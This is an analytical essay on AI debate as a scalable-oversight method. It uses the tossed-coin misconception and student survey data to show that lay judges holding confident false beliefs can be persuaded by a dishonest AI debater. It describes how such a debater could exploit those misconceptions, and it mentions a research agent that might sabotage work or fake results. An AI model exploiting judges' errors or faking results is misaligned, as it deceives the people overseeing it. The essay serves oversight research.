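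*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* proposes that AI systems cooperate instead of competing, and help a weaker judge by reducing their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify. This should help a judge who gets lost in a long argument, but it would not obviously help one who has trouble with the simple point itself, such as whether a puck slows down when nothing pushes against it.

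A debater who knows about a misconception may also prefer to defend it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) told language models about a judge whose outlook conflicted with the answer the model normally gave to a moral dilemma or other disputed question, then asked which side they wanted to argue. The models tended to pick the side that would suit the judge. In the two experiments with human judges, the researchers assigned the sides and the debaters knew nothing about the judge's views, so the results don't show what a debater could achieve by exploiting a mistake it knew the judge believed.

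### New facts and familiar experience

In one of the supersonic debates, the debater on the correct side said that Concorde, a British-French airliner, began commercial service in 1976. The opponent, who had not yet seen this argument, wrote in the same round that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". A judge who had never heard of Concorde only needed to believe one new fact to reject the opponent's claim. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it must change a belief they already hold. They offer this to explain AI judges' poor results, but it could apply to people too.

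A lay judge of a mechanics debate may have no such gap in their information. They have seen thousands of things slow down after a push and remember this correctly, but they explain it wrongly. The debater defending the correct answer has to show that friction explains the slowing better than a fading force does, because a date or a name can't refute the judge's experience.

Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar subjects because people favour evidence for their existing beliefs more strongly on subjects they know well. Their judges' average confidence before the debate was 58 out of 100, which fits the aim of studying weak beliefs. Rahman's judges were more familiar with their subject, COVID-19, and many held strong views about it. But living through a pandemic does not show people how much virus an infected person without symptoms carries, whereas pushing a trolley every week seems to confirm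 that motion needs a force.

Even with these easier beliefs, the improvements were modest. The normalized gain, which physics teachers use to measure improvement in a course, was 0.28 in Carro's main debate experiment and 0.19 in Rahman's debates, compared with 0.23 for an average lecture course. The comparison favors debate, because judges answered the same question again within minutes, while students took a whole test at the end of a course. Neither experiment tested a belief that people had confirmed for themselves since childhood. Such a belief would probably be harder to change, judging by the Arizona State students who watched a demonstration and then explained it away.

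## A lay judge hears a debate about the tossed coin

Suppose two AI systems debate Clement's tossed coin. The coin has left the hand and is still rising, air resistance is negligible, and the question is whether an upward force acts on it. The honest debater says no, the other says yes, and a judge who has never studied physics picks the winner. In this example, the figures about students are real, but the judge's confidence and the strength of the arguments are assumptions.

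### How many judges would start out wrong

The best guide is how students answer the same question before a physics course. One FCI question asks which forces act on a ball thrown straight up, and *Exploring Pedagogical Content Knowledge of Physics Instructors and Teaching Assistants* gives the answers of students at the University of Pittsburgh, where all the courses used traditional teaching. The table shows the percentage who chose each answer, with the options paraphrased from *AI and the FCI* (2023), a test of ChatGPT that reprints the question.

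| Forces on the ball | Algebra course, before (601 students) | Algebra course, after (899) | Calculus course, before (364) | Calculus course, after (296) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity throughout, plus an upward force that fades to nothing at the top | 64 | 50 | 51 | 31 |
| A fading upward force until the top, then gravity | 21 | 11 | 12 | 5 |
| Gravity and a steadily fading upward force | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
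| Gravity only (correct) | 12 | 35 | 33 | 61 |

Before the course, 88 per cent of the algebra students and 67 per cent of the calculus students answered wrongly, and nearly all of those who did chose an answer that included an upward force. Students guessing at random would have picked the fifth option about a fifth of the time. Hardly anyone picked it, which means few of the wrong answers can have been random guesses.

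Adults in general may do worse or better than students. Some never took physics, and others have had decades to forget it. The closest thing to a survey of them is a study by Hartshorne and colleagues, in which online participants answered 29 per cent of 121 mechanics questions correctly. The Pittsburgh algebra students averaged about 35 per cent on the FCI before their course. Because the questions differed, the scores don't show that adults know less than students, but they give no reason to think that people pick up Newton's laws with age.

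Experimenters tend to recruit careful readers as judges. The OpenAI team also turned away anyone who got a perfect score on an easy physics quiz, which would leave a group that reasons well but holds the usual beliefs about motion. Judges in a debate also choose between only two answers, and people without physics training are more accurate when they choose between two pictures than when they draw their own. It seems reasonable to guess that 70 to 85 per cent of judges without physics training would answer wrongly. The calculations below use 80 per cent.

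### How sure each judge would be

If 80 per cent of judges start with the wrong answer, those judges might all be nearly certain of it or all lean only slightly towards it, so the 80 per cent figure doesn't measure how sure each judge is. A debate would change their minds much more easily if they were only leaning.

Physics teachers sometimes measure students' confidence with the Certainty of Response Index, on which students rate their confidence in each answer from 0 (a total guess) to 5 (complete confidence). According to *Addressing misconceptions in university physics* (2024), a confident wrong answer may point to a misconception and an unsure wrong answer to a gap in knowledge, though confidence alone can't establish either. Some tests therefore also ask students to explain each answer and rate their confidence in the explanation.

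Mechanics seems to make people unusually confident. Planinić, Boone and colleagues had 170 high-school students rate their confidence in each answer on a physics test (*Exploring Alternative Conceptions From Newtonian Dynamics and Simple DC Circuits*, 2006). Whether right or wrong, the students were surer of their answers about Newtonian mechanics than of their answers to equally difficult questions about electric circuits. Everyone has thrown things, but few people have handled enough circuits to feel strongly about them. A judge of the coin debate would probably be surer than the judges in Carro's debates, whose confidence averaged 58 out of 100, so 80 per cent is a plausible starting confidence for a judge who is wrong.

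### How strong the arguments have to be

Bayes' rule gives the effect of evidence on a belief. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the debate = odds before × strength of the evidence

The strength is how many times more likely the judge would be to hear these arguments if there were no upward force than if there were one.

A judge who is 80 per cent sure of the upward force gives the truth odds of 1 to 4. Evidence that favours the truth by 4 to 1 brings this judge to even odds, and anything stronger produces the right verdict. To be 90 per cent sure of the truth, which is odds of 9 to 1, the judge needs evidence of 9 / (1/4), or 36 to 1. An undecided judge, like most of those in the debates about short stories, needs only 9 to 1.

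| Initial confidence in the wrong answer | Evidence needed for even odds | Evidence needed to be 90% sure of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 13.5 to 1 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 36 to 1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 81 to 1 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 891 to 1 |

Suppose 80 of 100 judges start out wrong, and the debate multiplies every judge's odds on the truth by 6. If the 80 start out 80 per cent sure of the wrong answer, they end up 60 per cent sure of the truth, and all 100 verdicts are right. If they start out 90 per cent sure of the wrong answer, they end up only 40 per cent sure of the truth, and 80 verdicts are wrong. The same number of judges start out wrong in both cases, so an experimenter who recorded only their initial answers could not have predicted the result.

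This arithmetic is too favourable to debate because it leaves out belief bias, which makes arguments seem weaker to a judge who rejects their conclusion. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues describe this bias in *Confirmation Bias* as a challenge for methods like debate, since it can lead evaluators into systematic errors. Suppose a debate shifts an undecided judge's odds by a factor of 6 against the upward force, but shifts the odds of a judge who starts 80 per cent sure of that force by only a factor of 3. The second judge will still be 57 per cent sure of it at the end.

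The honest debater could try to reach 36 to 1 with two arguments worth 6 to 1 each, but their strengths multiply only if the arguments are independent. If both rely on Newton's second law, a judge who doubts the law will doubt both, and the second argument may add very little. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that existing forms of debate have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

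### Seven judges

A vote among seven judges would not fix a misconception that most of them share. Suppose each judge is right 30 per cent of the time after the debate, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least four of the seven are right is

35 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7³ + 21 × 0.3⁵ × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3⁶ × 0.7 + 0.3⁷ ≈ 0.126

or about 13 per cent. With 21 judges it drops below 3 per cent. In practice the errors may not be independent, since the judges read the same debate and have the same misconception. In the extreme case where all seven always agree, the majority is right 30 per cent of the time, exactly as often as one judge. So in neither case is it worth hiring the other six.

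The debate needs to get the average judge past 50 per cent accuracy. In Carro's experiment, judges with the wrong general belief went from 20 to 44 per cent. That is a big improvement for each judge, but a majority of seven independent judges at 44 per cent would be right only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for judges at 60 per cent.

*Cognitive Science*, part of UK AISI's research agenda, includes open questions about pooling several judges, letting them discuss the case, and giving confident judges more weight. Giving confident judges more weight might do harm in mechanics, because those who hold the impetus belief may be just as sure as the few who know it is wrong.

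### What each debater can say

The dishonest debater's case is easy to make. The judge has felt the push of tossing a coin and knows that a harder push sends it higher. The debater can say that the push stays in the coin, gravity gradually uses it up, and the coin turns round when the push is gone. This story doesn't sound technical, and it matches every toss the judge has seen. The debater can also make the honest side look absurd by asking how a coin could go up with only a downward force on it.

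To answer this, the honest debater needs to know which version of the story the judge believes, and experts are poor at guessing that. The Pittsburgh study asked 30 physics instructors to name the most common wrong answer to each FCI question. For the thrown ball, only 47 per cent of the instructors and 16 per cent of 25 graduate students identified it. Yet 94 per cent of the instructors spotted the same belief in a question about a tennis ball in flight after being hit. Most of the students who were wrong about the thrown ball already accepted that gravity acts all the way up, so an honest debater who used two turns to prove this would waste them, since only the extra force is in dispute.

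A good way to argue against the extra force is to work out what it would do. Suppose it equals half the coin's weight throughout the rise and is gone on the way down. A coin that left the hand at 3 metres per second would then rise 92 centimetres instead of 46. It would fall under full gravity and reach the hand at 4.2 metres per second. Any upward force that acted only during the rise would make the coin return faster than it left, but tossed coins don't do this.

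The judge can check this without trusting either debater. If the leftover force existed, the coin would take about 1.4 times as long to rise as to fall. The two times are actually equal, apart from a small effect from air resistance, and a phone video of a high throw will show this. But some judges may explain the video away, as some Arizona State students did with a demonstration.

The honest debater can also ask which object is pushing the coin up. The hand is some way below the coin, and pulling it away after the toss doesn't change the coin's flight. The dishonest debater can reply that the Earth isn't touching the coin either, which sounds fair. The honest debater then has to explain that the Earth is still there to pull the coin, while nothing is there to push it up. This is correct but subtler than the reply it answers, and some judges will score the exchange as a draw.

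A familiar version of the problem may help, although starting with the garden hose didn't clearly help students with the steel ball. The honest debater could also accept part of the judge's intuition, following Robertson and colleagues, by granting that the throw gave the coin momentum and adding that gravity has to remove all of it before the coin can turn round. This explains how the coin can rise with only a downward force on it, and lets the judge keep the idea that the throw matters. It also makes it harder for the opponent to defend the claim with one sense of "force" and draw conclusions from it with another.

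### One verdict or a lasting change

Unlike a physics course, the coin debate needs to produce only one correct answer. It succeeds even if the judge returns to the impetus belief the next morning, or decides for the honest side only because the other debater contradicted itself. The poor record of lecture courses is therefore a less direct argument against debate than it first seems.

But a system of supervision needs many verdicts, and the same misconception will turn up in other forms. Before the Pittsburgh algebra course, 60 per cent of students thought the cable of an elevator rising at a steady speed pulled harder than gravity. Afterwards 62 per cent did, even though correct answers about the thrown ball had nearly tripled. Students also added new physics to the old belief without replacing it. When asked about a puck on a frictionless surface, 31 per cent named only gravity and a forward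 force before the course, and 8 per cent did after it, because most students now knew that the surface pushes up on the puck. The share who named gravity, the upward push and a forward force was 45 per cent before the course and 48 per cent after it. If judges learn in the same way, debaters may have to address the impetus belief again in each new debate.

AI systems can teach physics well in a short time when nobody is arguing against them. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues at Harvard ran a randomised trial with 194 undergraduates on a physics course. Over two weeks, every student had one lesson with an AI tutor and one in an interactive class with experienced instructors. The students learned more from the tutor, and in less time. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes he had planned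 to use in class and told it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer.

However, the lessons were about surface tension and fluid flow. People have seen plenty of both, but they are less likely to have a firm theory of them than of thrown objects. The tutor was also more like an honest adviser than a debater, since it worked from correct material and had no opponent. The trial is good evidence that AI explanations can teach students physics, but it provides little evidence about how well they would work against an equally able system defending the student's original belief.

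### The assumption of good human input

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at UK AISI (2025), outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. Training by debate is supposed to make the agent honest. One condition for this is "good human input", meaning that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that judges actually get.

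Human time is expensive, so a model that imitates human judges would decide most of the debates. The assumption therefore requires that people not make too many systematic errors and that the model not add too many of its own. Random errors should average out over long training, but if most people believe in the upward force, even a model that imitates them perfectly will reward the debater that defends it.

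Buhl and colleagues suggest testing people's judgment with trial debates in subjects where the answers are known. Elementary mechanics would be a good choice, since its answers are undisputed and researchers have already catalogued people's misconceptions about it. But judges who do well there might do badly on questions that nobody can check, and nobody knows how many systematic errors would be acceptable. Buhl and colleagues limit their proposal to questions about AI research, on which they expect people to be less biased than on moral or emotional ones. Even so, they expect good human input to be one of the hardest conditions to meet.

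One suggested remedy is to let debaters block claims that people are likely to get wrong. In the coin debate, the honest debater could stop the judge from deciding directly whether an upward force acts on the coin, and make the verdict depend on whether the coin returns to the hand faster than it left.

UK AISI has worked out a version of this idea for debates where one side defends a claim and the other attacks it. The attacker may mark a small share of questions, say 2 per cent, as ones where human answers can't be trusted, and fill in any answers it likes. The claim stands only if its defender has an argument that still holds with those answers. If the claim is that an upward force acts on the coin, an honest attacker can mark that question and overrule the judge's intuition. If a claim is true and the attacker is dishonest, the defender needs another argument for the same conclusion,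 such as one based on the coin's return speed.

It's hard to decide which questions the 2 per cent is a share of. People might be wrong on only 2 per cent of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters can bring them other questions. If half of all debates end on a question that people get wrong, the judges will be wrong half the time.

### Screening the judges

Testing judges first and sending away those who have the misconception would work for the coin. But only 12 per cent of the Pittsburgh algebra students answered the question about the thrown ball correctly before their course, so an experimenter recruiting from a similar group would have to test about eight people for every judge.

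Some of those who pass will not understand the physics. Dufresne, Leonard and Gerace (2002) compared students' answers to one FCI question with their answers to two related ones, and found that students who got the first right more often than not lacked a deep understanding. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidates understand the coin, 20 guess between two options and 70 hold the impetus belief. Ten guessers will pass along with the ten who understand. If candidates have to get three such questions right, only two or three guessers will pass, so about 80 per cent of all who pass will understand.

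The three questions could be about the force on the coin as it rises, at the top and as it falls. *Applying a resources framework to analysis* (2007) explains why researchers score such questions as a group in another mechanics test. A student may say that the force is constant and downward as the coin rises and falls, but zero at the top, where the coin is momentarily at rest. That student gets two of the three questions right but still confuses force with motion.

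Even a good pretest screens judges only on the questions it includes. After the Pittsburgh calculus course, 61 per cent of students were right about the thrown ball and 44 per cent were right about the elevator. So at least 17 of every 61 students who would have passed a pretest on the ball were wrong about the elevator. A pretest also needs an answer key, which exists for coins and elevators but not for the questions that debate is meant to settle. And if experimenters trained debaters to persuade judges who had all passed the coin question, dishonest debaters would learn to exploit mistakes the pretest didn't cover, such as those about the elevator.
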